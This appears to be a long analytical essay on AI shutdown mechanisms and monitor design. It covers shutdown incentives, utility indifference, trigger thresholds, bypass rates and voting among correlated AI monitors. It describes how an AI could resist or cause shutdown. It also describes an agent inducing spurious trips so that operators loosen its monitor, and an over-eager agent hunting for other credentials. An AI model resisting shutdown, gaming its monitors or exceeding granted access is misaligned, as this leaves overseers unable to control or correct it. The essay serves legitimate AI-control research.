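In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up today's 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering tomorrow's 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up early to prevent a later shutdown, or to cause one if it prefers to be off. Designers could train impatient agents, but those would be less useful. The theorem treats shutdown as the end of the agent's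 activity, so it doesn't directly cover an AI that accepts temporary stops now to avoid others later, but such an AI would also be accepting an early loss for a later benefit.

Thornley doubts that training the AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown would be enough to prevent such tampering, because the AI might learn to avoid only the kinds it encountered in training. For example, a developer might train it not to disable the monitor but never think to train it not to set the monitor off too often.

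### Making an AI indifferent to being stopped

An AI that didn't care whether it was stopped would gain nothing from a bypass, so V would be zero. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied whether designers could build such an AI. In the paper's model, the agent acts, programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives a payoff for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does.

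An agent has an incentive to prevent its shutdown if the payoff for shutting down is too low, and to cause it if the payoff is too high. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent expects 7. It would do better to give up one unit of work to make sure nobody presses the button, which would leave it with 9. If shutting down is worth 16, the agent expects 13, but it could get 16 by getting someone to press the button.

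*Utility indifference* is a way of balancing the two payoffs, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed for an AI whose guard sits with a finger on a detonator. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown payoff:

correction = expected value of normal work if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

With a shutdown payoff of 4, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so both outcomes are worth 10 and the agent won't give up anything to change the odds. The correction has to be updated as the agent's prospects change. Otherwise, an agent whose prospects suddenly improved would again have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

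One of two serious problems Soares and colleagues found is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its shutdown working. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even a trivial inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. Such an agent wouldn't cause false trips to get a bypass, but it wouldn't make any effort to undo a bypass, and it might remove a safeguard because that made its work slightly easier.

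The other problem gives the agent a new reason to cause trips. Before anyone presses the button, an indifferent agent acts as if nobody ever will, so it considers only futures in which the button stays unpressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the agent expects 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A coding agent built this way might trip its monitor whenever a task was going badly, and its operators could easily conclude that the monitor malfunctioned on hard tasks.

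They thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might stop the AI from managing the news, but that its lack of incentive to keep the shutdown working would be harder to fix. The correction is also difficult to apply in practice, because today's language models have no explicit payoff into which a designer could write it, and training may not produce such a precise balance.

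Later researchers disagree about whether an AI should ever cause its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an agent that must never block a shutdown that is due or cause one that isn't. Thorstad drops the usual ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe should encourage people to stop it. Operators would want an AI to report its own dangerous behavior, even if the report might cause a trip. Developers should therefore discourage spurious trips without teaching the AI to keep its monitor from raising alarms.

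### AIs that want the stop itself

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building an AI whose only final goal is to shut down, a goal that work on the shutdown problem usually treats as a defect. The AI's environment would keep it from shutting down until it had done useful work or developed a dangerous ability. To guard against hacking, for example, designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open. An AI that learned to hack would then use the skill to switch itself off.

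Such an AI might cause trips, but for nearly the opposite reason from an AI that wants freedom. It would want the shutdown to stay sensitive and in force, so a bypass would work against its goal. The effect on staff could still be the same, because they will get tired of restarting a system that keeps stopping, whatever the AI's motive.

Raising the trigger threshold might help distinguish an AI that wants to be shut down from one that wants a looser monitor. The first would need to produce stronger evidence of danger, so its behavior would probably get worse. The second would have what it wanted and could stop causing false trips. But the false trips would also stop if the monitor had been oversensitive and the higher threshold fixed it.

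The main objection to shutdown-seeking AI is that it would manipulate or frighten people into stopping it. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent unable to press its own button might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores a similar proposal, and Conitzer notes that nobody wants an AI to shut itself down by blowing up the world. A trip caused by real harm isn't spurious, and the operators would be right to stop the AI.

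Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers would learn from such failures while the AI was safely off, and could then change its environment so that misbehaving no longer benefited it. They suggest a slow shutdown, which first cuts the AI's computing power enough that it can't continue to manipulate anyone or speed up the process. This would also reduce the reward for a false trip. They admit that flawed training might produce an AI that tries to shut down as many times as possible. For operators, this could be the worst source of spurious trips, because every restart would give the AI another chance to trigger a shutdown.

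### Trips that no one intended

Over-eager agents are a much better documented source of unwanted stops. Anthropic calls an agent over-eager when it tries to help but goes further than its user would approve of. In one case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Anthropic tuned its classifier to this kind of behavior and to honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

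An agent that doesn't understand why it is failing can quickly trigger many blocks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under security restrictions like those in many companies. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so each block looked like an ordinary technical failure. Under the strictest rules, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records ran into at least one block. Trials that hit the limit on network access averaged 10.5 refusals, while those that hit the limit on administrative privileges averaged 1.4. The agents rarely gave up. On tasks that were still solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while more runs timed out or ended in a wrong answer.

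A monitor that raised an alarm for every refusal would therefore produce about ten alarms from one agent trying, say, to download a software library. Staff would find nothing dangerous behind most of them. Five of the tasks accounted for half of all blocks, so a few changes to the rules or the tasks might prevent many of the false alarms.

Sometimes a false trip is due more to the rule than to the agent. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) counts 64 refusals during seven weeks of research with a coding agent. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together, and the software refused the whole chain even though only one command contained anything the rules guarded against.

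Agents don't always persist. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in only 5 of 90 steps, and all five attempts came from the same combination of agent software and model. In one run, though, that combination kept trying and sent seven requests that the gate refused. The gate identified itself in each refusal, unlike the silent restrictions that Davidovich and colleagues used. The two studies' tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but telling an agent plainly that a rule has stopped it is an easy way to discourage pointless retries.

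Better training should also reduce unwanted stops. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, according to OpenAI.

Lowering a monitor's sensitivity is a poor fix for false alarms if struggling agents and rule-breaking agents behave alike. *The behavioral detection that made us fail*, a forum post, describes a small test in which a monitor was as likely to flag an innocent agent stuck on a bug as one trying to break the rules. Both typed messy commands. When the developer lowered the monitor's sensitivity to get rid of 33 false alarms, the share of rule-breakers it caught fell from 50.0% to 9.1%. The developer deployed the change anyway. The test is too small to establish how common this is, but it shows how innocent agents can lead a developer to weaken a monitor, which is almost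 everything a scheming agent would want.

### What the lack of documented cases means

Anthropic's article on Claude Code's classifier reported that the company checked every model it released and didn't see models pursuing their own goals in practice. If that is generally true, few AIs so far have had the lasting aims that the argument requires. An AI that does have them may also find an easier route than causing false trips. In October, OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring directly, and an agent with that kind of access doesn't need to cause alarm fatigue.

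If an AI got its monitor loosened by causing false trips, developers might never find out. The record would show a run of false alarms, an adjustment to the monitor and then fewer alarms, as it would after a good repair. Developers could test for the behavior by giving a model a long simulated job in which false trips lead to a looser monitor, and the same job with a monitor that never changes. If the model caused more false trips when they loosened the monitor, the developers would have the first direct evidence that the incentive affects its behavior. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the model might have recognized the test.

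## Setting the trigger threshold

A monitor usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose how high a score triggers the shutdown. The standard rule is to weigh the harm of a false stop against the harm of a miss. This rule is based on the assumption that the shutdown will stay in use, which may not be true after many false stops.

### The standard rule

Let p be the probability of danger given everything the monitor has seen, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false stop. As with the choice between answering and ignoring an alarm, stopping is cheaper on average when pM > (1 − p)F, or

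p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of danger. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false stop, the shutdown should trigger once the odds pass 1 to 10, a probability of 1/11, or about 9.1%.

The base rate determines how strong the evidence must be to reach those odds. Suppose ten cases in a million are dangerous and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and must reach 1 to 1,000, so the monitor needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one. If better training makes dangerous cases ten times rarer, the evidence must be 1,000 times as likely, so a threshold that was right for last year's model may be too sensitive for this year's.

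Different kinds of stop need different thresholds, because they cost different amounts. In this invented example, a miss costs as much as 10,000 hours of work:

| Response | Cost if false | Justified when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | 3 minutes | 0.0005% |
| Pause one session | 2 hours | 0.02% |
| Stop a training run | 1,000 hours | 9.1% |

The table assumes that each response would prevent all of the harm. Blocking one action often won't, because the agent may try something else, so a designer should count only the harm the response would prevent.

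A company's stopping rule can also show how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false pause. OpenAI expects its responders to pause an activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that a highest-priority alert is false. If that means being 99% sure, they should pause even at a 1% chance of danger, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false pause.

When the monitor is a language model, one option is to tell it how bad each kind of error is and let it decide. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four AI code reviewers. The reviewers estimated the probability of failure for each of 720 proposed code changes, half of which had failed their tests. One version of the prompt treated both kinds of error as equally bad. Another treated accepting a bad change as ten times worse than rejecting a good one,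 and gave the matching threshold for rejection, a failure probability of about 9.1%.

The evidence was the same in both versions, so the estimates should have been the same, but they moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, in different directions for different reviewers. Some of this was noise, since the reviewers also gave different answers when asked the same question twice, but for three of the four the shift was clearly larger than the noise. One reviewer seems to have partly copied the threshold. It gave exactly that number as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, and never did so in matching cases where the prompt didn't contain the number. With the high cost in the prompt, all four reviewers made worse decisions than they would have by rejecting every change.

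The remedy is to ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary code compare it with the threshold. Kudum and colleagues applied the ten-to-one rule in code to the estimates the reviewers had given when both kinds of error counted equally. All four reviewers did better, but they now accepted at most 2.25% of the changes.

The same can happen with a shutdown if its designer sets the cost of a miss very high and the monitor can't separate danger from harmless work well enough. The rule then calls for stopping nearly every case, which in effect means not running the system until the monitor improves. Real danger is much rarer in AI monitoring than bad code was in this test, so the cost ratio would have to be much higher to produce this result. Someone who regards a miss as a possible catastrophe may well choose a ratio that high.

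### How spurious trips reduce protection

The standard rule counts the work that a false stop interrupts, but leaves out its effect on the people who can bypass the shutdown. What matters for safety is

protection = detection × chance that the shutdown is still active

Detection here is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor catches, or one minus its miss rate. With assumed figures, a less sensitive shutdown can protect better:

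| Shutdown | Detection | Chance of a bypass | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Less sensitive | 85% | 5% | 81% |
| Less sensitive, after induced trips | 85% | 40% | 51% |

The sensitive version would be the better choice only if its chance of being bypassed were below 15%. In the last row, an attacker has reduced protection from 81% to 51% without making the monitor less accurate.

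Testers had a 13.6% detection rate with Claude Code's old permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Multiplying the detection rate by the share of sessions with prompts on gives protection of about 10%. The classifier has an 89% detection rate, so it would still protect better if users bypassed it in 88% of sessions. This comparison combines a detection rate from testers with a bypass rate from ordinary users, and some of the sessions without prompts may have run in isolated environments where little could go wrong.

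OpenAI saw the same kind of bypass among users of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that approval requests frustrated users, some of whom switched to a mode without enforced limits. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that begins with "python", and such commands can do almost anything.

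The formula treats bypasses and danger as unrelated. But security research probably sets off more false alarms than routine work, which gives the people doing it more reason to ask for an exemption, and it may also be where an AI could do the most damage. If so, the formula overstates the protection.

The standard rule can take bypasses into account by adding them to the cost of a false stop. Let d be the increase in the chance of a bypass caused by one more spurious trip, and L the harm expected while the bypass lasts. The shutdown should then act when

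p / (1 − p) > (F + dL) / M

Suppose a false stop does 1 unit of harm through lost work, a miss does 1,000 and a bypass would do 5,000. If each false stop raises the chance of a bypass by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 5 units of expected harm, for a total of 6. The threshold therefore rises from a 0.1% probability of danger to 0.6%.

Nobody seems to have measured d for an AI shutdown, and it is unlikely to be constant. Operators may tolerate the first few spurious trips and lose patience after one more. The extended rule is therefore most useful for showing that a designer can also make each false stop less disruptive. This lowers both F and d, so the shutdown can stay sensitive.

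### A million Claude Code actions a day

In Anthropic's published measurements, Claude Code's classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of dangerous actions. If it checked a million actions a day and ten were dangerous, it would block about 4,000 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, and let about two dangerous ones through. Only about 0.2% of its blocks would stop anything dangerous.

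Blocking may still be worthwhile even with about 480 false blocks for every correct one. By the standard rule, it is worthwhile if a miss does more than 480 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block wastes a minute, a miss would have to waste more than about eight hours, and deleting a production database would easily do that.

The miss rate is the least certain number here. It comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The share of blocks that are correct would stay close to 0.2% across that range, because it depends mostly on the base rate and the false-positive rate.

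The number of blocks doesn't show how many were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about one in ten sessions with 26 checked actions would contain at least one false block.

The classifier reaches its low false-positive rate in two stages. The first is told to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of over-eager ones. Only flagged actions go to the second stage, which gets the same information but reasons about it before answering. The second stage cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. On a separate set of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

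In the million-action example, the first stage flags 85,000 harmless actions and the second clears 81,000 of them. Adding the second stage also lets about one more dangerous action through each day. Blocking everything the first stage flags would make sense only if a miss did about 78,000 times as much harm as a false block. If each false block wastes a minute, a miss would have to do as much harm as losing 1,300 hours of work. Leaking a company's source code might do that much harm, but most over-eager actions wouldn't.

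This comparison is a better guide to the threshold than the overall ratio of 480 to 1, because a threshold can look good on average even when the drawbacks of catching the last few cases far outweigh the benefits.

In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, asking for a tidier set of code changes doesn't give Claude permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

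### Better evidence at the same threshold

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks, but better evidence can reduce both. Anthropic tried to improve the evidence in its work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In a two-week trial, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work.

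Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. The result on unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against the shared ones. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened version, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking more readily. The 7% can't replace the 17% in the example, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious and the 17% comes from an agent trying to be helpful.

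The timing of a block also affects the error rates. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the choice between blocking a risky change when the agent makes it and blocking it when somebody runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops many changes that would never have done harm, while waiting gives the monitor better evidence but only a few chances to act.

Anthropic published the 0.4% and 17% rates when the classifier ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so the current rates are probably different.

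### Blocking the action and leaving the session running

If every false block ended the session, a task with 250 checked actions would have a 37% chance of finishing, and one with 1,000 would have about a 2% chance. Claude Code avoids this by blocking only the flagged action and letting Claude look for a safer way to do the task.

Codex works in a similar way, and OpenAI's figures suggest that this can leave users with few interruptions. In what Trębacz and colleagues call an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. A second AI reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would have had to answer all 720 requests under manual approval.

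In another test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Not all of the other 0.9% are errors, because people approve some requests they should refuse. The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of over-eager behavior.

Leaving the session running lets a dangerous agent try again. With a miss rate of 17% and independent errors, an agent that attempts three dangerous actions has a 43% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. If the agent keeps trying nearly the same thing, the errors probably aren't independent, and the chance is closer to 17%. Either way, a run of blocks is evidence about the agent as well as the individual actions, and it may justify pausing the session, which is more disruptive.

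### Three blocks in a row or twenty in total

Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for permission after three consecutive blocked actions or 20 in one session. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total.

If errors are independent, the probability that three particular actions in a row would all be falsely blocked is 0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004, or about one in 16 million. At a million actions a day, this would happen about 23 times a year. Three blocks in a row would then be a good sign that something was wrong with the agent or its instructions.

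The limit of 20 behaves differently because false blocks add up over a long session. A session with 5,000 checked actions has 20 false blocks on average and reaches the limit about half the time, even if the agent never does anything dangerous. With 2,500 actions the chance is about one in 300, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. As agents take on longer jobs, whether a session reaches this limit will depend increasingly on its length.

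According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit is a rate, so at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, independent errors would practically never reach it, however long the agent worked. But an agent that tried something forbidden on every sixth review could continue indefinitely without reaching either limit. Claude Code would pause the same agent after about 120 checked actions. A designer could limit both the rate and the total number of denials, with the limit on the total growing in proportion to the length of the session.

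False blocks come in clusters even without an attacker, because struggling agents tend to keep retrying. Suppose that after one false block, each of the next two actions has a 30% chance of being falsely blocked. The 4,000 false blocks a day would then produce about 360 runs of three false blocks every day, compared with 23 a year if false blocks were independent. A designer should therefore measure how often ordinary work reaches a limit rather than calculate it from the false-positive rate.

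The one-in-16-million figure assumes that false positives are independent, and an attacker can remove that independence entirely. Someone who can repeatedly get an agent to do harmless things that look dangerous needs only three blocks in a row. The AI itself could do the same by choosing its actions. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about their systems, and suggests reporting false positives or having an administrator list more of those systems as trusted. This advice is sensible for ordinary errors, but if someone had induced the blocks, following it would complete the second link of the attack and possibly the third.

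Some details of Claude Code's limits make them harder to abuse. Users can't change the limits, so an annoyed developer can't raise them. When a separate safety check stops the classifier from processing a request, Claude Code denies the action but doesn't count the denial toward either limit. An outsider who can trigger these denials can therefore block individual actions, but can't use them to push the session into manual approval.

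The response at the limit matters as much as the number. In an interactive session, the decision goes to a person, and a single approval switches auto mode back on. The testers' record with dangerous commands suggests that this person will often just approve. In sessions with no one to ask, Anthropic originally ended the process at the limit. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. The change prevents false stops in unattended jobs, but the limit no longer stops an agent that keeps looking for a way around the block.

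### Setting a spurious-trip budget

The designer first sets a budget for spurious trips based on what operators will tolerate, then looks for a threshold that fits it. Suppose a company runs 50,000 research jobs a month, and its shutdown ends a whole job when it trips. In past months with more than five spurious trips, engineers began asking for exemptions, so the designer sets the budget at five a month.

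The average number of trips has to be lower than the ceiling, because the number varies by chance from month to month. If trips are independent and average three a month, they will exceed five in about one month out of twelve. An average of three trips per 50,000 jobs requires a false-positive rate of no more than 0.006%, far below the 0.4% rate of Claude Code's classifier. If the designer replays 50,000 recorded harmless jobs and the monitor raises no false alarms, the designer can be 95% confident that it meets this requirement.

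The designer then measures the miss rate at that threshold. If the miss rate is too high, it would be better to give the monitor more evidence, stop something smaller than a whole job, or require a second sensor to agree. Exceeding the budget is a poor solution because the extra trips would lead to the exemptions that the budget was meant to prevent.

Another way to reduce false trips is to give the monitor fewer harmless cases to judge. When too many routine actions in Codex need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow them instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Exempting one command that runs a project's tests removes many harmless requests. The exemptions have to be narrow, though, because exempting every command that starts with "python" also removes much of the protection.

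The budget should also reflect how much time each trip wastes and who loses it. At a minute each, Claude Code's 4,000 false blocks a day would take up 67 hours of its agents' time, spread over many sessions. One false stop of the training run in the earlier table wastes 1,000 hours. A company therefore needs a separate budget for each kind of stop, perhaps thousands of blocked actions a day but only one stopped training run a year. It should also check how many trips each team gets. Three a month across a company may be tolerable, but if all three hit the same team, that team will want an exemption.

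Engineers who protect industrial control systems set a similar quantity, the average time between false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) uses it in place of the threshold because it means more to operators. In the paper's model, the defender's loss is the loss from false alarms divided by the average time between them, plus the damage an attacker can do without setting off an alarm. Allowing more time between false alarms requires a higher threshold, which lets an attacker do more damage undetected. Three spurious trips a month means an average of ten days between trips, which operators can easily check.

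### Raising the threshold under attack

A jump in spurious trips can mean something has changed. If errors are independent and average three a month, a month with ten or more should occur only about once in 75 years. The cause might be a new model, a new kind of work, a fault in the monitor or an attacker, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Raising the threshold in response to induced trips can give the attacker most of what a bypass would have given, without anyone switching the shutdown off. In the earlier table, induced trips had raised the chance of a bypass to 40% and reduced protection to 51%. Suppose the operators then raise the threshold, which brings the chance of a bypass back to 5% but cuts detection to 60%. Protection rises to 57%, which looks like an improvement but is still well below the 81% before the attack.

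The higher threshold may not even stop the trips. Raising it slightly removes many ordinary false alarms, because most of them are borderline cases. But an attacker chooses how suspicious the evidence looks and may be able to make it strong enough to cross the new threshold. Each time the operators respond by raising the threshold, the miss rate goes up.

The extended rule has this weakness too. Its d, the effect of one more spurious trip on the chance of a bypass, is likely to be largest when operators are close to giving up. Updating the rule during an attack would therefore raise the threshold, which is what the attacker wants. The rule's inputs should come from ordinary operation before the jump.

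Umsonst and colleagues propose changing the threshold at random from time to time, so that an attacker who wants to stay hidden can't be sure how much they can do without setting off the alarm. They tested the idea in a simulation of connected water tanks, with an attacker who gains nothing once an alarm sounds. Someone inducing trips, however, wants the alarm to sound and can use evidence strong enough for the highest threshold. Random changes would also make the number of ordinary false alarms vary more, which would make a deliberate increase harder to notice.

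Raising the threshold is right when harmless work causes the trips and the old setting was too tight, as with at least some of the low-altitude alerts at Guam. If the monitor also flags too many harmless recordings from before the jump in trips, the threshold needs to change whether or not there is an attacker. Otherwise it should stay the same while someone looks for the cause. Operators who can't tolerate the trips in the meantime could limit what each trip stops, for example by pausing only the sessions that have read a suspect document, which leaves the monitor's miss rate unchanged.

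## Requiring several sensors to agree

If the sensors mostly make different mistakes, requiring several of them to agree can reduce both false trips and missed dangers. Moving the trigger threshold can't reduce both. Process plants have long used M-out-of-N voting for this, such as two-out-of-three (2oo3).

### Voting in process plants

In Ye's example, the pressure in a pipeline must not exceed 48 bar, and three transmitters measure it. If at least two report that it is too high, a logic unit closes two valves, either of which is enough to stop the flow. One faulty transmitter can't by itself close the pipeline or keep it open in an emergency.

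The vote covers only the transmitters, so a fault in the logic unit can still stop the flow, as can either valve closing by itself. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, therefore add up the spurious-trip rates of the sensors, the logic and the valves. A vote among AI monitors has the same limit. It can't prevent a false stop caused by the software that counts the votes, or by a service like Control Room failing closed.

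Designers have to compare this total with the maximum spurious-trip rate that IEC 61511 requires them to choose. Under the standard's first edition, IEC (2003), they must write a specification before they build the system, and it must include this maximum, the trip points, the response time and the arrangements for bypasses. The specification must also identify causes that could make several parts fail together. Ye notes that the standard gives no formula for checking whether a design meets the maximum.

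### Spurious trips and missed trips

Suppose each sensor gives λ false signals a year, and each false signal lasts until the sensor is repaired, which takes D years. A single sensor then causes λ spurious trips a year. Under 1oo2, either of the two sensors can trip the system, so the rate is 2λ.

Under 2oo2, the two sensors together give 2λ false signals a year, but the system trips only if the other sensor also gives one before the first is repaired. The chance of that is about λD, so the spurious-trip rate is 2λ × λD = 2λ²D. Under 2oo3, any of the three sensors can give the first false signal and either of the other two can give the second, so the rate is 3λ × 2λD = 6λ²D.

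These rates assume that the sensors fail independently. In practice, a power surge or a calibration mistake may affect all of them. If β is the share of false signals that come from such shared causes, the full rate for 2oo3 is

spurious trips per year = 6[(1 − β)λ]²D + βλ

Missed trips follow the opposite pattern. If each sensor misses a real danger with probability q, a 1oo2 system misses it only if both sensors do, while a 2oo2 system misses it if either does. In the table, each sensor gives one false signal a year, takes eight hours to repair and misses 1% of real dangers. The results also include shared causes, which account for 5% of each kind of error, but the formulas leave them out.

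| Rule | Spurious trips per year | Result | Chance of a missed trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ | 1 a year | q | 1% |
| 1oo2 | 2λ | about 2 a year | q² | 0.06% |
| 2oo2 | 2λ²D | 1 in 19 years | about 2q | 1.9% |
| 2oo3 | 6λ²D | 1 in 18 years | about 3q² | 0.08% |

This is why 2oo3 is attractive. It has almost as few spurious trips as 2oo2 and almost as few missed trips as 1oo2.

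Shared causes account for nearly all of the spurious trips that remain under 2oo3. Eight hours is 0.00091 years, so independent false signals cause 6 × 0.95² × 0.00091, or about 0.005 trips a year, and shared causes add 0.05. If all false signals were independent, the system would trip falsely about once in 180 years. Requiring all three sensors to agree would lengthen the interval between false trips only from 18 years to 20, and the system would then miss nearly 3% of real dangers. Halving the shared causes would lengthen the interval to 33 years.

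Slow repairs also undo much of the benefit. If a faulty sensor kept signaling for a month, the 2oo3 system would trip falsely about once every two years, because during that month a false signal from either of the other two sensors would be enough to trip it. An AI company that leaves an oversensitive monitor in the vote while building a better version has the same problem.

A false signal is noticeable, but a sensor that no longer responds to danger may look normal until somebody tests it. Ye's formula for missed trips therefore uses the time between tests in place of the repair time used in the formula for spurious trips.

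Voting doesn't help when sensors correctly detect something harmless. Lundteigen and Rausand add such events to the trip rate separately, whatever the voting rule. Their example is a welding flame that sets off a fire detection system. Three flame detectors may well agree, because there is a flame. For an AI shutdown, the equivalent might be an authorized security exercise that every monitor flags as an attack.

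### How many sensors an attacker must corrupt

Under M-out-of-N voting, an attacker has to make M sensors report danger to force a trip. To block a real trip, the attacker has to silence N − M + 1 sensors, so that fewer than M can report the danger.

| Rule | Sensors to corrupt to force a trip | Sensors to corrupt to block a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2oo4 | 2 | 3 |
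| 3oo5 | 3 | 3 |

With N sensors, the number an attacker must corrupt to force a trip and the number needed to block one always add up to N + 1. If N is fixed, making a trip harder to force therefore makes it easier to block. Moving from 2oo4 to 3oo4, for instance, raises the number needed to force a trip from two to three and lowers the number needed to block one from three to two. A system needs at least three sensors to prevent one corrupted sensor from forcing or blocking a trip, and at least five to prevent two from doing so.

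A designer who worries only about missed danger will favor a low M, so that few sensors have to agree before the system shuts down. But a low M also makes it easier for an attacker to cause false trips. If those trips lead operators to bypass the shutdown, the attacker no longer has to corrupt any sensors to get past it.

The designer also has to decide how to count a sensor that stops responding. If a 2oo3 system counts it as reporting danger, one more signal is enough for a trip, and an attacker can stop the AI by disabling two sensors. If the system ignores it, both remaining sensors must agree, so an attacker who has disabled one needs to silence only one more to prevent a shutdown. Ignoring it briefly while paging someone to restore it is probably a reasonable compromise when the other two sensors are healthy.

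### What AI monitors have in common

The table's counts are for an attacker who has to corrupt each sensor separately. AI monitors may give less protection than that. Suppose a shutdown trips when two of four sensors report danger: an activation classifier, a model that reads the agent's written reasoning, a model that reviews its action log, and a sensor that records its network connections. A web page about stealing passwords might set off both the activation classifier and the reasoning monitor, because the agent processes the text and then reasons about it. That one page would be enough to trip the shutdown. The action log and the network sensor would show nothing unusual unless the agent acted on what it read.

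Two monitors may also be misled by the same text if they share a base model, or learn the same mistakes if they share training data. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, Anthropic trained an activation classifier on scores from another of its classifiers. Any systematic error in those scores could pass to the new classifier, even though it inspects the model's internal activity rather than its text.

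Sensors that read different inputs protect better against outsiders than against the supervised AI, because the AI produces the activations, reasoning, actions and connections they read. The AI could set off several sensors at once by attempting something harmless that looks dangerous. But this would leave evidence in several places, making the trip harder to blame on one faulty monitor.

### How often AI monitors make the same mistakes

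The most discouraging figures come from panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

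effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The panel's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

A correlation that high would remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose three monitors each have the 0.4% false-positive rate of Claude Code's classifier and all check the same million harmless actions. One monitor alone would block 4,000 of them. A two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote would block 48 if the errors were independent, but about 1,600 if 39% of each monitor's false positives were shared by all three.

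Monitors from different developers may help somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product data for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Together, its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. The last finding is a bad sign for voting, since companies will want to use their most accurate models as monitors.

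None of these tasks involved detecting danger. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 monitors from nine model families on code with hidden backdoors. Combining monitors from different families did not measurably improve detection. When Jha chose monitors using one set of attacks and tested them on another, the best single monitor scored 0.733 and the best panel of three scored 0.723, where 1 is perfect. The panels averaged their monitors' scores rather than voting. The largest monitor had only 32 billion parameters, so frontier models might behave differently.

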